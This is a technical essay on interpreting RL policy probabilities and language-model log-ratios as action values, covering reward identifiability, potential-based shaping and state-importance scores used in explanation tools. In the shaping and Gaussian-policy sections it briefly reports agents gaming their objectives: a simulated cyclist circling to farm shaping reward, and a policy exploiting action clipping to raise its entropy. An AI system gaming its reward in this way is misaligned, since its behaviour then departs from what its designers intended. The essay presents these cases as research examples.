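| Gap | Log-odds at t = 100 | Log-odds at t = 1,000 | Log-odds at t = 10,000 | Final log-odds with a bonus of α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 1 |
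| 0.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 0.1 |

A gap of 1 after 1,000 units of training and a gap of 0.1 after 10,000 units both give log-odds of 7.6. Even when the training time is the same, the log-odds understate how much the gaps differ. After 1,000 units, a gap of 1 gives log-odds only 1.4 times as large as a gap of 0.1 does.

In this example the better action is always the more probable one, but with three actions the order of the probabilities can be wrong for a while. Mei and colleagues discuss a bandit with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and a policy that starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The average reward is 0.149, so the best action's logit rises in proportion to 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085, and the second-best action's in proportion to 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.038. The second-best action is already five times as probable as the best one, and at first its lead grows. The policy eventually converges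 to the best action, but an explanation produced early in training would rank the two best actions in the wrong order.

In larger problems, this phase can be very long. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that softmax policy gradient is guaranteed to converge with exact gradients but can need exponentially many steps or more. It links this slow convergence to optimal actions whose probability is close to zero.

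These calculations use exact gradients. A real agent samples its actions and often receives noisy rewards, so two training runs on the same bandit can finish with different log-odds. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, writes that this noisy case is properly understood only for two actions, even with a softmax policy and Gaussian rewards. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) proves a limit on how much reward the agent loses while it learns, if the learning rate is small compared with the gaps. If the junction were a bandit with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 and the agent had a million tries, the learning rate would have to be below about 0.000007. The paper calls a requirement of this size "disappointing". An agent with a higher learning rate may also learn well, but the proof does not cover it.

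### Natural policy gradient sums past advantages

The distortion in the bandit arises because an ordinary gradient step shrinks as an action becomes improbable. Natural policy gradient removes this effect by rescaling the step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its weights. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that, for a softmax policy with separate logits, the update becomes very simple:

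new logit = old logit + η/(1 − γ) × A(s,a)

Here η is the learning rate, and A is the advantage under the current policy. How often the agent visits the state no longer matters. If training starts from equal probabilities, the log-odds between two actions after many updates are η/(1 − γ) times the sum of their action gaps under each earlier policy.

In a bandit the gap never changes, so the log-odds are proportional to it. After the same training, a gap of 1 gives log-odds 10 times as large as a gap of 0.1. A developer who knew the learning rate and the number of updates could divide them out and recover both gaps, even if training used no entropy bonus.

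In a longer task, the gaps change as the policy improves, so the probabilities depend on the history of the robot's training, including the advantages of policies that it no longer follows. Suppose that η/(1 − γ) is 0.01 and that the first 100 versions of the junction robot drive badly after a left turn, which makes turning right better by 2. Later versions drive well, which makes turning left better by 1. After 200 of these, the gaps sum to −200 + 200 = 0, and the robot turns left and right equally often even though left is now better. After 300, the log-odds of turning left are 1, which happens to match the current gap. After 500, they are 3.

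An entropy bonus makes this history fade. In the natural policy gradient that Schulman, Chen and Abbeel derive for training with a bonus, each update also removes a fraction of the existing preference. With α = 1 and the same step size, the robot would lose 1% of its old log-odds at each update and gain 0.01 times the current gap. An advantage from 500 updates ago would then have less than 1% of its original weight. The log-odds would settle at 1, the value the identity gives, because the loss and the gain are equal there.

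### PPO and small bonuses

PPO's clipping limit of 1.2 times the old probability corresponds to a rise of about 0.18 in the log-probability. An action with an advantage of 2 and an action with an advantage of 20 can both reach this limit, and their log-probabilities then rise by about the same amount. After many such updates, the log-probabilities reflect how often an action looked better than average more than how much better it was.

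Clipping should not change the policy that training converges to, because it has no effect while the old and new probabilities are equal. A PPO agent that had converged with a constant bonus on the current step's entropy should therefore still satisfy the identity, as far as its network allows. However, developers usually stop training after a fixed number of steps, and the probabilities may still be changing even if the score is steady.

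The size of the bonus is a bigger problem. With α = 0.01, the setting in the Atari runs above, a gap of 1 corresponds to log-odds of 100, so the worse action would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even without a bonus to slow it down, exact gradient training on the two-action bandit would need about 10⁴³ units of time to reach that probability. For any realistic training time, such a policy behaves almost as if it had no bonus, and its log-odds depend mainly on how long it trained. Training can realistically satisfy the identity only for gaps of a few hundredths, which correspond to log-odds of about 3.

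O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that the action values of the converged policy get closer to those of the optimal policy as α shrinks. Their measure of the remaining error is at most α times the number of actions divided by e, or about 0.011 for three actions and α = 0.01. Developers who want good performance therefore have a reason to keep α small, but a small α makes the log-probabilities hard to interpret.

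Some developers lower α during training. If they halve it, the log-odds must double before the identity holds again, and a policy that is still adjusting will match neither the old α nor the new one. If α falls to zero, the policy has no finite log-odds to reach. Multiplying the log-probabilities by the final α would then give every action an advantage of zero.

### How researchers have used the identity

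O'Donoghue and colleagues used the identity to improve training. Their method, PGQL, computes each action's value from the policy's probabilities and a critic's state value, then applies Q-learning to these values using stored experience. They tested it on the full set of Atari games against Q-learning and A3C, the actor-critic method that PGQL extends. PGQL did best in 34 games, Q-learning in 10 and A3C in 7, with 6 ties. PGQL's median score from random starting positions was 146% of an expert human's, compared with 107% for A3C.

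The results show that the implied values are good enough to learn from, but not that they are accurate, since the stored experience could account for some of the improvement. The Q-learning step also changes the point training converges to, so the implied values become a mixture of the policy's own action values and more optimistic ones.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel also built an agent whose action values are the state value plus α log π, and found that its learning closely matched that of an ordinary actor-critic agent. Again, they compared learning and scores. None of these papers compares the values implied by the probabilities with returns measured from simulated runs. A straightforward test would be to take each action in a sample of states, let the policy continue, and plot the measured gaps in return between actions against their log-odds. If the identity holds, the points should lie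 on a straight line with slope α. Value-based agents would need a test too, because Schulman, Chen and Abbeel note that Q-learning's value estimates are "very inaccurate" in practice.

Dpic, an explanation method introduced in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021), already relies on the identity. It turns a policy network into a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that people can read. A small tree cannot copy every decision, so Dpic aims to minimize the advantage lost through the tree's mistakes. To obtain advantages from any network, Li and colleagues assume that it follows the maximum-entropy model with a temperature of 1, "without considering how these policies are trained". The advantage of an action is then log π(a|s). At the junction, a tree that turns right instead of left would lose 1, and a tree that waits would lose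 8.

Li and colleagues tested the method on standard control tasks, a version of the video game Pong, a commercial fighting game and a self-driving simulator. The trees kept more of the original reward than trees that only imitated the network's actions. This is encouraging, but a tree can benefit even from rough estimates of how much reward each action loses. If the true temperature were 0.01, every estimated loss would be 100 times too large, but the same tree would still have the lowest total loss. Errors that differ between states are more harmful, because a state where long training has made the network nearly deterministic would count as more important than it is. Users of Dpic see only the tree's rules, but a dashboard that told them "waiting loses 8 units of reward" would need the assumption to be true.

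### Language models

Developers of language models often start from a finished model, called the reference model, and train it further while penalising it for moving away from the reference. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, multiplied by a weight β. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel's derivation covers this case, with the entropy bonus as the special case in which the reference gives every action the same probability. At the optimum, the soft advantage of a token is

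A(s,a) = β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

A token's advantage depends on the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, not on the trained probability alone. Suppose the reference model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the trained model gives them 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The first two are now equally probable, but with β = 0.1 their advantages are −0.029 and 0.041, because training lowered the probability of the first and raised that of the second. The first token's high probability comes from the reference model, which learned it before this training.

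*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (Rafailov et al., 2024) applies this reading to language models and describes such a model in its subtitle as "secretly a Q-function". The idea is attractive for models tuned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers and trains no critic. Anyone with the model's weights from before and after tuning can compute the log-ratio for every token in an answer and see which tokens became more or less probable.

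*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) uses the log-ratio between a DPO-tuned model and its reference as a token-by-token training signal for another model. It also offers a simpler version that drops the reference model and treats a single language model's log-probability as the advantage. This requires a much stronger assumption, because a model trained only to predict text gives a token high probability when it is common in that position. Its log-probabilities are advantages only if the reward is, in effect, for writing likely text.

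Here too, the result is exact only under strict conditions. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) defines the implicit advantage relative to the earlier version of the model that generated the training answers. It proves that the log-ratios equal the optimal soft advantages if the model fits its training target perfectly and the training data cover every feasible answer, which no real dataset does for long texts. Partway through training, the log-ratios need not be consistent with any set of action values. Recovering absolute action values still requires a separate state value.

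Text generation avoids one difficulty that robots face, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. This changes when the model can use tools whose output varies. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* warns that the equivalence can then fail, because a target that favours high-reward sequences may credit the model with outcomes it does not control. Suppose a search tool returns a useful page (reward 1) half the time and a useless page (reward 0) otherwise, so that the average reward is 0.5. The paper's formula for the deterministic case, β times the logarithm of the average of e^(reward/β), gives 0.93 for β = 0.1. An explanation based on this figure would rank the search above an action with a guaranteed reward of 0.8.

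*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also questions how well these implicit rewards work in practice. One likely weakness is that the log-ratio depends on an answer's exact wording. Two answers with the same meaning but different wording have separate probabilities, and training can raise one without raising the other. A user comparing their log-ratios could then conclude that training had favoured the content of one answer, when it had only favoured the phrasing.

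## What an action distribution cannot tell

Better training would remove many of the errors in action values calculated from log-probabilities, but some questions about the junction would remain unanswered even if the network had converged perfectly. If two robots have different action values but the same probabilities in every state, no calculation on the probabilities can distinguish the robots.

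*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a general test. The paper studies reward learning, in which a program infers a reward function from behaviour or from people's judgements. In its framework, one object determines another if any two reward functions that produce the same first object also produce the same second one. For example, action values determine the best action, but the reverse is not true, because left is best with both (10, 9, 2) and (5, 1, 0). If the probabilities do not determine a quantity, nothing computed from the probabilities alone can determine it either.

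### The ladder of information

The objects that an explanation might use can be ordered so that each follows from the one before it, given the environment, the policy and α.

| Rung | At the junction | What the step down to this rung discards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | One number for each state, action and next state | The split into reward components |
| Action values | (10, 9, 2) | How the reward depends on the next state |
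| Advantages | (0.27, −0.73, −7.73) | The value of the state |
| Policy trained with an entropy bonus | (0.731, 0.269, 0.0002) | The scale, for anyone who does not know α |
| Best action | Left | The sizes of the gaps and the order of the other actions |

If the developers used maximum-entropy training, the values and advantages are the soft versions. A DQN outputs action values, but its behaviour, apart from exploration, shows only the best action. A policy network trained perfectly without an entropy bonus also ends up showing only the best action.

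### Three changes that leave the probabilities alone

Add 100 to every action value at the junction, so that (10, 9, 2) becomes (110, 109, 102). With α = 1, every term in the softmax grows by the same factor, e¹⁰⁰, which cancels in the division:

e^(Q(s,a) + 100) / Σ_b e^(Q(s,b) + 100) = e^Q(s,a) / Σ_b e^Q(s,b)

The probabilities are still (0.731, 0.269, 0.0002), so we cannot tell from them whether the robot's expected return is about 10 or about 110. Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse, that changing the inputs of a softmax leaves its output the same only if every input changes by the same amount. We can therefore recover the differences between the actions' values from the probabilities, but not the value of the state.

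A designer could easily make this change by accident. Suppose the robot's task never ends and the designer adds 10 to the reward for every step. With γ = 0.9, every action value in every state rises by 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100, and the best policy stays the same. If the task ended with a delivery, the extra reward would change the robot's behaviour, because the robot could collect more of it by delaying the delivery.

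If we now double every reward and α, both terms of the training update double, so training settles on the same policy. The action values become (20, 18, 4), and the log-odds of left against right are (20 − 18)/2 = 1, as before. The same probabilities therefore fit a robot that loses 1 unit of reward by turning right and a robot that loses 2. This ambiguity affects only people who don't know α, such as an outside auditor who receives only the network. A developer can look α up in the training settings.

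The third change concerns reward components. Suppose the reward is the sum of a speed term and a safety term, and two designers divide the same total differently:

| Action values | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, first robot | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Safety, first robot | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Speed, second robot | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety, second robot | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Total, both robots | 10 | 9 | 2 |

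The first robot turns left because left is safer, though slower, and the second because left is faster, though less safe. Training uses only the total reward, so with the same random numbers the two robots would receive identical updates and end up with identical networks.

Networks that output action values can lose this information too. An ordinary DQN trained on the total reward would output (10, 9, 2) for both robots. XRL-DINE can show the split only because it trains a separate network for each reward channel.

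### Reward shaping

Adding the same amount to every state's value does not affect comparisons between states, but reward shaping does. In reward shaping, developers give an agent extra rewards to help it learn faster. This is common, but a badly chosen extra reward can change what the agent learns to do.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 unit of reward per move and earns 100 at the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. The total reward for a move forward and a move back rises from −2 to 1, so the agent can collect more reward by going round in circles than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a report of this behaviour from an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated cyclist rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

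Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state a potential, Φ(s), and each step earns the extra reward

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the states along the bicycle's route have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting, each move forward adds 3 to the reward and each move back subtracts 3. Going forward and then back therefore gives a total reward of −2, as it did originally.

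With discounting, the extra rewards over a whole run add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it does not depend on the agent's actions. For any policy, therefore,

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

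The two shifts cancel in the advantage, as the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out, so the optimal policy stays the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that soft action values shift by the same amount, so the action probabilities of a policy trained with maximum entropy don't change either. According to Ng and colleagues, multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the optimal policy, but any other change may alter it unless one assumes more about the environment.

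A tool that compares the values of different states can therefore give opposite explanations of identical behaviour. In the earlier example of XRL-DINE's Reward Channel Extremum, the junction was worth 10 and the states after left, right and waiting were worth 12, 11 and 10.5, so the dashboard marked the junction as a local minimum. Suppose a second robot's designer gives the junction a potential of 0 and each of the other three states a potential of 5. This robot receives an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for leaving the junction and loses the equivalent on the next step. The junction is still worth 10, but the next states are now worth 7, 6 and 5.5. The dashboard would mark the same junction as a local maximum, although both robots have the same best action in every state.

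Explanations that use only the gaps between values within a state are not affected by this. HIGHLIGHTS and the "critical states" method would pick out the same moments for both robots. The relative version of XRL-DINE's dominance chart would also look the same, because subtracting each channel's worst value removes the shift.

The marks for the shaped robot correctly describe the rewards it trained on, but they mislead a user who takes them as statements about the task, such as "the robot is in a bad place". A developer who knows the potential can add it back to the values before showing them, so a record of any shaping is worth keeping.

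In the extreme case, where the potential equals the optimal state value, Klassen notes that every state has an optimal value of 0 after shaping, which would make learning easy. This gives designers a reason to choose potentials close to the optimal state values. In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 per step. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent moves in a random direction. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A state 8 moves from the goal therefore has a potential of −10, which is close to its true value, so its value after shaping is about 0. The closer the potential is to the optimal state values, the fewer high and low points an explanation tool can find.

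Two agents with the same rewards can also have different values during training. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent whose action values start at the potential Φ(s) makes the same updates as an agent that receives the shaping rewards. For a broad class of policies, the two agents' behaviour is indistinguishable. Their action values start Φ(s) apart and change by the same amounts, so the gap remains. An agent without shaping whose action values start elsewhere will therefore have different action values early in training, even if it behaves like the shaped agent.

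### What each rung reveals about the reward

Reward shaping is one of several changes that Skalse and colleagues use to measure how much each object reveals about the reward function. They assume a finite number of states, a known environment and unlimited data. An object "determines the reward up to" certain changes if those changes, and no others, leave the object as it was. Four of their results match the ladder:

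- Action values determine the reward up to a redistribution across next states. This holds for the action values of any known policy, for optimal ones and for soft ones.
- Advantages determine the reward up to the same redistribution and potential-based shaping.
- The probabilities of an entropy-regularised policy with a known α determine exactly as much as advantages do.
- The set of best actions in every state determines the reward only up to changes that keep those actions best.

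Redistribution matters when an action can have several results. Suppose a left turn leads to an empty corridor half the time and a crowded one the other half. One designer gives the robot a reward of 4 for turning left in either case, and another gives it 8 if the corridor is empty and 0 if it is crowded. The average is 4 under both designs, so the action values are identical, and you can't tell from them whether the reward depends on crowds. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the action values determine it completely.

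A user would notice the difference when asking what would happen if the corridor became busier. If the corridor is crowded 9 times out of 10, a left turn still earns 4 under the first reward but averages only 0.8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one, a reward that fits the old action values perfectly can have any average.

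The result for entropy-regularised policies is more encouraging. If α is known, an explainer can recover the advantages exactly from the action probabilities, using the identity between log-probabilities and values. The proof covers the maximum-entropy policy and a softmax over the optimal advantages. The result for advantages applies to a policy that has converged with a bonus on the current step's entropy alone.

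Keeping only the best action loses much more information. The same best actions are compatible with any state values, and with any gaps between action values as long as the best actions still have the highest values. At the junction, left remains best if the values change from (10, 9, 2) to (10, 9.99, −1,000), or to (10, 2, 9), which reverses the order of right and waiting.

Random choices are therefore more informative than deterministic ones if their probabilities depend on the action values. Skalse and colleagues find the same effect in people's judgements. If a judge makes more mistakes when two routes are nearly equal in value, the frequency of the mistakes shows how much better one route is, whereas a judge who never makes a mistake shows only which route is better.

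Observers who see a deterministic policy may know even less than the bottom rung suggests, because they can't tell whether an action the robot never takes is worse or equally good. If such ties are possible, a reward of zero everywhere fits every policy. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) examine what this means for a short "driver's test" that would show whether a robot's policy is optimal under a person's own reward function. Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only ask the robot which action it would take, but possible if the tester can ask about rewards, values or preferences between whole routes. Their proof assumes that the robot acts optimally for some reward function, and that this function and the person's are both weighted sums of the same known features.

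A second source of information can fill some of the gaps. For example, a developer can add a PPO critic's state value to the advantages calculated from the probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity if each contains information the other lacks.

These results limit what even an ideal method could recover, and real conditions are usually worse. Recordings of an agent's behaviour contain no information about states it cannot reach. The explainer must also have the right model of how the agent chooses. Some agents, often including people, don't discount each further step by the same factor γ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, by Skalse and Abate, shows that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't provide enough information about the reward to identify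 even the correct optimal policy.

The information is still useful for some purposes despite this ambiguity. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* calls all the rewards that fit the data equally well the "feasible set", and measures how much performance an application loses if it relies on the wrong one. A similar check for an explanation item is whether it is true for every reward in the set. If α is known to be 1, "turning right loses 1 unit of reward" passes this check at the junction, but "the junction is a low point" fails because shaping can make it a high point.

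### Action values are also a summary

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that, after ordinary training, nobody can recover what a value-based agent expects its actions to lead to, because the action value is "a bottleneck on the information exposed".

Their proof is a small example without discounting. From the start, s₀, the agent moves up to s₁ or down to s₂ and receives no reward. It then moves up or down once more, and the episode ends:

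| First move | Second move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 2 |
| Up | Down | 1 |
| Down | Up | 1 |
| Down | Down | 2 |

Whichever way the agent starts, it can still earn 2, so both optimal action values at s₀ are 2. One optimal policy goes up twice and another goes down twice. The state value is 2 under both, so we can't infer from it which route the agent expects to take. If several such examples follow one another, even more possible futures share the same value.

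Yau and colleagues state the theorem for any environment with more than one optimal policy, and the example depends on the tie. Someone with the action values for every state and an accurate model of the environment could trace the agent's route by following the best action from state to state, and would be unsure only where actions tied. The example is a stronger objection to methods that have only the current state's values, such as a program that predicts an agent's future from earlier agents with similar values. Ties also occur in less artificial tasks. In Taxi, a standard test where the agent drives a passenger across a grid, the researchers found a state whose best and second-best actions belonged to two equally good routes.

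Even without a tie, the action values would not change if the designer swapped the rooms that the left and right turns lead to but kept the reward for each turn the same. A user would need a map as well as the values to know where the robot is going.

Yau and colleagues want to know which future states the agent's values came from during training. Simulating the policy would show which states it leads to, but these can differ from the states the values came from, for instance if the training environment differed from the simulated one. The researchers therefore record expected future states while the agent learns.

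Replacing an ordinary DQN with a policy network therefore loses no information about destinations or reward components, because the DQN's output never contained it. When two actions are tied in value, the policy network's output can even predict the agent's next move better. If early successes happened to favour the upper route, a network trained without an entropy bonus might go up from s₀ with probability 0.99, so its output would predict the first move. Action values of (2, 2) would show only that both moves are equally good. With an entropy bonus, the trained network would go up and down equally often, and neither output would predict the route.

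## Measuring how much a decision matters

Suppose the junction robot makes 10,000 decisions in a day and its developer has time to review 20 of them. To choose which ones, the developer needs a score for state importance, which is how much the choice of action matters in a state. Ranking decisions by this score requires less information than a statement like "turning right loses 1 unit of reward", because the ranking stays the same if every action value doubles. State importance is therefore a promising item to include in explanations of agents that output only probabilities.

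### Scores from action values

The simplest score comes from HIGHLIGHTS, the method that builds video summaries of an agent's behaviour. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the difference between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

At the junction, this is 10 − 2 = 8. HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in 50 simulations and keeps the five most important states it finds, leaving a gap between them so that the clips don't overlap. Each state appears in a 40-step clip so that viewers can see what led to the decision and what followed. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. This prevents the summary from filling up with clips of nearly the same moment. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses HIGHLIGHTS summaries as the baseline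 for its user study.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average of all N actions instead:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − (1/N) Σₐ Q(s,a)

A state is critical if this score exceeds a threshold. At the junction, the score is 10 − 7 = 3. A robot that otherwise always takes the best action would lose 3 on average by picking its action there at random.

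Other researchers subtract the second-highest action value from the highest, which gives 1 at the junction. *I Don't Think So* (2021), a paper on comparing agents, credits this version to Huber and colleagues. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses it for a Pac-Man agent.

The three formulas measure how much the agent loses by making the worst mistake, a random mistake or the smallest mistake, and they can disagree sharply. Amir and Amir warn that their score, which uses the worst mistake, may make little sense when there are many possible actions, because the agent will never consider the worst one. If a robot has 100 possible movements and one of them always drives it into a wall, nearly every state gets a high score.

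*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises a different objection, that a high best-minus-worst score doesn't mean the decision was difficult. In its Pac-Man example, the score picks out states where Pac-Man is right next to the food. Eating it rather than moving away makes a large difference to the reward, but nobody needs guidance there because the right move is obvious.

### Scores from action probabilities

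Huang and colleagues also define critical states for agents that output only probabilities. In their definition, a state is critical if the entropy of the action distribution is below a threshold t:

H(π(·|s)) < t

The idea depends on the entropy bonus, which favors random behavior in states where the action hardly affects the return. Huang and colleagues point out that without the bonus, training can produce a nearly deterministic policy, which makes every state look critical.

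IxDRL, a toolkit for analysing trained agents, offers two scores based on probabilities. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, extend their earlier interestingness elements to neural networks and define the following, where J is the evenness measure from that earlier work:

- Confidence = 1 − 2J
- Riskiness = 2 × (largest probability − second-largest probability) − 1

Confidence and riskiness both range from −1 to 1. At the junction, J is 0.53, so confidence is −0.06. Riskiness is 2 × (0.731 − 0.269) − 1 = −0.08.

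Riskiness is meant to highlight states where choosing the right or wrong action can dramatically affect the outcome. Sequeira and Gervasio write that it is "best computed for value-based RL algorithms", as the best action value minus the worst. Their agents learned by policy gradients, so they use action probabilities instead, and they expect riskiness to be similar to confidence in most cases.

IxDRL also reports several quantities based on the state value, which a PPO critic can supply. "Goal conduciveness" measures how fast the value is rising or falling, and "incongruity" has the same formula as the simplest advantage estimate in PPO. If the robot moves from a state worth 10 to one worth 5 without a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9, the incongruity is 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −5.5 before scaling. The negative result means that something went worse than expected, but a different action might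 not have helped, for example if someone had closed a door.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) uses a fourth score based on probabilities, the largest log-probability minus the smallest. It adapts an earlier score by Lin and colleagues that uses the probabilities themselves. Taking the logarithm makes a large difference.

### A stairwell and an empty hall

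Two more states show how the scores can fail. In the first, the junction robot approaches an open stairwell. It can pass on the left or right, which are equally good, or drive straight ahead and fall down the stairs. The action values are (10, 10, −100). With α = 1, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and about 10⁻⁴⁸, or effectively (0.5, 0.5, 0).

In the other example, a second robot crosses an empty hall where its route hardly matters. The action values are (10, 9.95, 9.9), but its developers trained it with α = 0.01. If the policy has converged, its action probabilities are about (0.993, 0.007, 0.00005).

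| Score | Junction | Stairwell | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst action value | 8 | 110 | 0.1 |
| Best minus mean action value | 3 | 36.7 | 0.05 |
| Best minus second-best action value | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Entropy (low means critical) | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| IxDRL confidence | −0.06 | −0.26 | 0.93 |
| IxDRL riskiness | −0.08 | −1 | 0.97 |
| Largest minus smallest probability | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
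| Largest minus smallest log-probability | 8 | 110 | 10 |

The stairwell has by far the highest HIGHLIGHTS score but the minimum riskiness, −1. Entropy, confidence and the difference in raw probabilities also rank the stairwell as the least important of the three states and the hall as the most important, which is the reverse of the correct order. With an entropy threshold of 0.5, the hall would be the only critical state.

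The robot's policy at the stairwell is sound. Its entropy reflects how many actions the policy treats as acceptable, in this case two, but not how bad the third action, driving on, would be. The entropy would be the same whether driving on led to a loss of 100 or a million.

The riskiness formula compares the two most probable actions, so it gives −1 whenever two actions are tied for best. This problem isn't due to probabilities, since the best-minus-second-best score uses action values and fails at the stairwell for the same reason. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that riskiness may help identify states where one action is particularly undesirable, but with three or more actions the formula leaves out the least probable one.

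Entropy wrongly marks the decision in the hall as critical because it measures the gap between action values relative to α. For a choice between two actions in a policy that satisfies the identity between log-probabilities and action values, the entropy is 0.58 if the gap equals α, 0.04 if it is 5α and 0.0005 if it is 10α. Gaps of 10α and 10,000α therefore give almost the same entropy, and a small α makes nearly every decision look critical.

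The range of log-probabilities avoids this ceiling. Under the identity, the range multiplied by α equals the HIGHLIGHTS score, which is 8, 110 and 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for the three states. Within one policy, α is the same everywhere, so a developer can rank the states without knowing it. A developer comparing the two robots does need α, because otherwise the hall, with a range of 10, would look more important than the junction, with a range of 8.

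This score depends on the smallest probability, which is usually the least accurate number in the output. Unless the policy was trained to convergence with an entropy bonus, the range may also reflect how long it was trained more than how much the decision matters.

### Policies that draw from a bell curve

The entropy of a Gaussian policy depends only on its standard deviation, σ:

H = ½ ln(2πe σ²)

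In common PPO implementations, the network outputs a mean for each state, but each dimension of the action has a single learned σ that is the same in every state. If σ is 5 degrees, the entropy is 3.03 at the stairwell, in the hall and at the charging station, so an entropy threshold marks either every state as critical or none. For continuous actions, IxDRL replaces evenness with a dispersion coefficient based on relative entropy, but any measure that uses only the width of the curve has the same problem.

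The range of log-probabilities doesn't help either. Suppose the robot can steer up to 90 degrees in either direction. If the mean is straight ahead, the log-density at the farthest angle is 90²/(2 × 5²) = 162 lower than at the mean. If the mean is 40 degrees to the left, the difference is 130²/(2 × 5²) = 338. The score would rate every sharp turn as more important than driving straight, even when the robot is driving straight along a ledge.

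SAC's network outputs the spread as well as the mean, so the entropy can vary between states. Huang and colleagues trained their agents with SAC. Its objective rewards randomness, so it should suit an entropy score better than most methods. They still found action values more reliable. They explain that a policy may learn to exploit features of the environment, such as action clipping, to increase its entropy.

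Suppose a robot's steering command must lie between −1 and 1, and the environment replaces anything above 1 with 1. A Gaussian policy with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 then steers fully to one side in all but about 3 of every 100,000 draws. The robot's behaviour is practically deterministic, but the Gaussian's entropy is 1.42 nats, higher than the 0.69 nats of a policy that steers uniformly at random between −1 and 1. If the policy outputs such a distribution when the robot has to swerve around a pedestrian, the swerve will get a low importance score because the entropy is high.

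Huang and colleagues present this finding as practical experience and give no figures. The mechanism is plausible, but it applies only if training measures the entropy before clipping. Their alternative also has limits, because SAC's critic estimates soft action values.

### What the user studies tested

Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS with three Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned a small payment for each correct choice.

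In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with randomly chosen clips. For example, if 60% of choices had been correct with random clips, about 78% would have been correct with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, which were particularly misleading because the best agent seemed to take more risks early on.

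A second experiment, with 48 participants, confirmed the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS over random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on the original when participants compared the two weaker agents, the hardest pair to tell apart, but not significantly for the other pairs. Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In one comparison, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident.

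The importance scores come from the agent's own action values, so a weak agent's scores may miss important states. Amir and Amir suggest this as one possible reason participants clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS summaries only for the best agent.

Huang and colleagues ran two studies on whether seeing critical states helps people judge when to trust a robot. The first had 72 participants and used the video game Pong. The researchers assembled sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one error. Some participants saw a correct set, others saw a set with a missing state, an extra state or a wrong action, and a control group learned only that the policy won 95% of its games.

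Participants trusted the policy much less when they had seen a wrong action. Sets with missing or superfluous states did not significantly change their ratings, although there was weak evidence that participants who saw such sets would take control more often. Almost half of those who saw the correct set would have taken control in a critical state, even though they had seen the policy act correctly in similar states.

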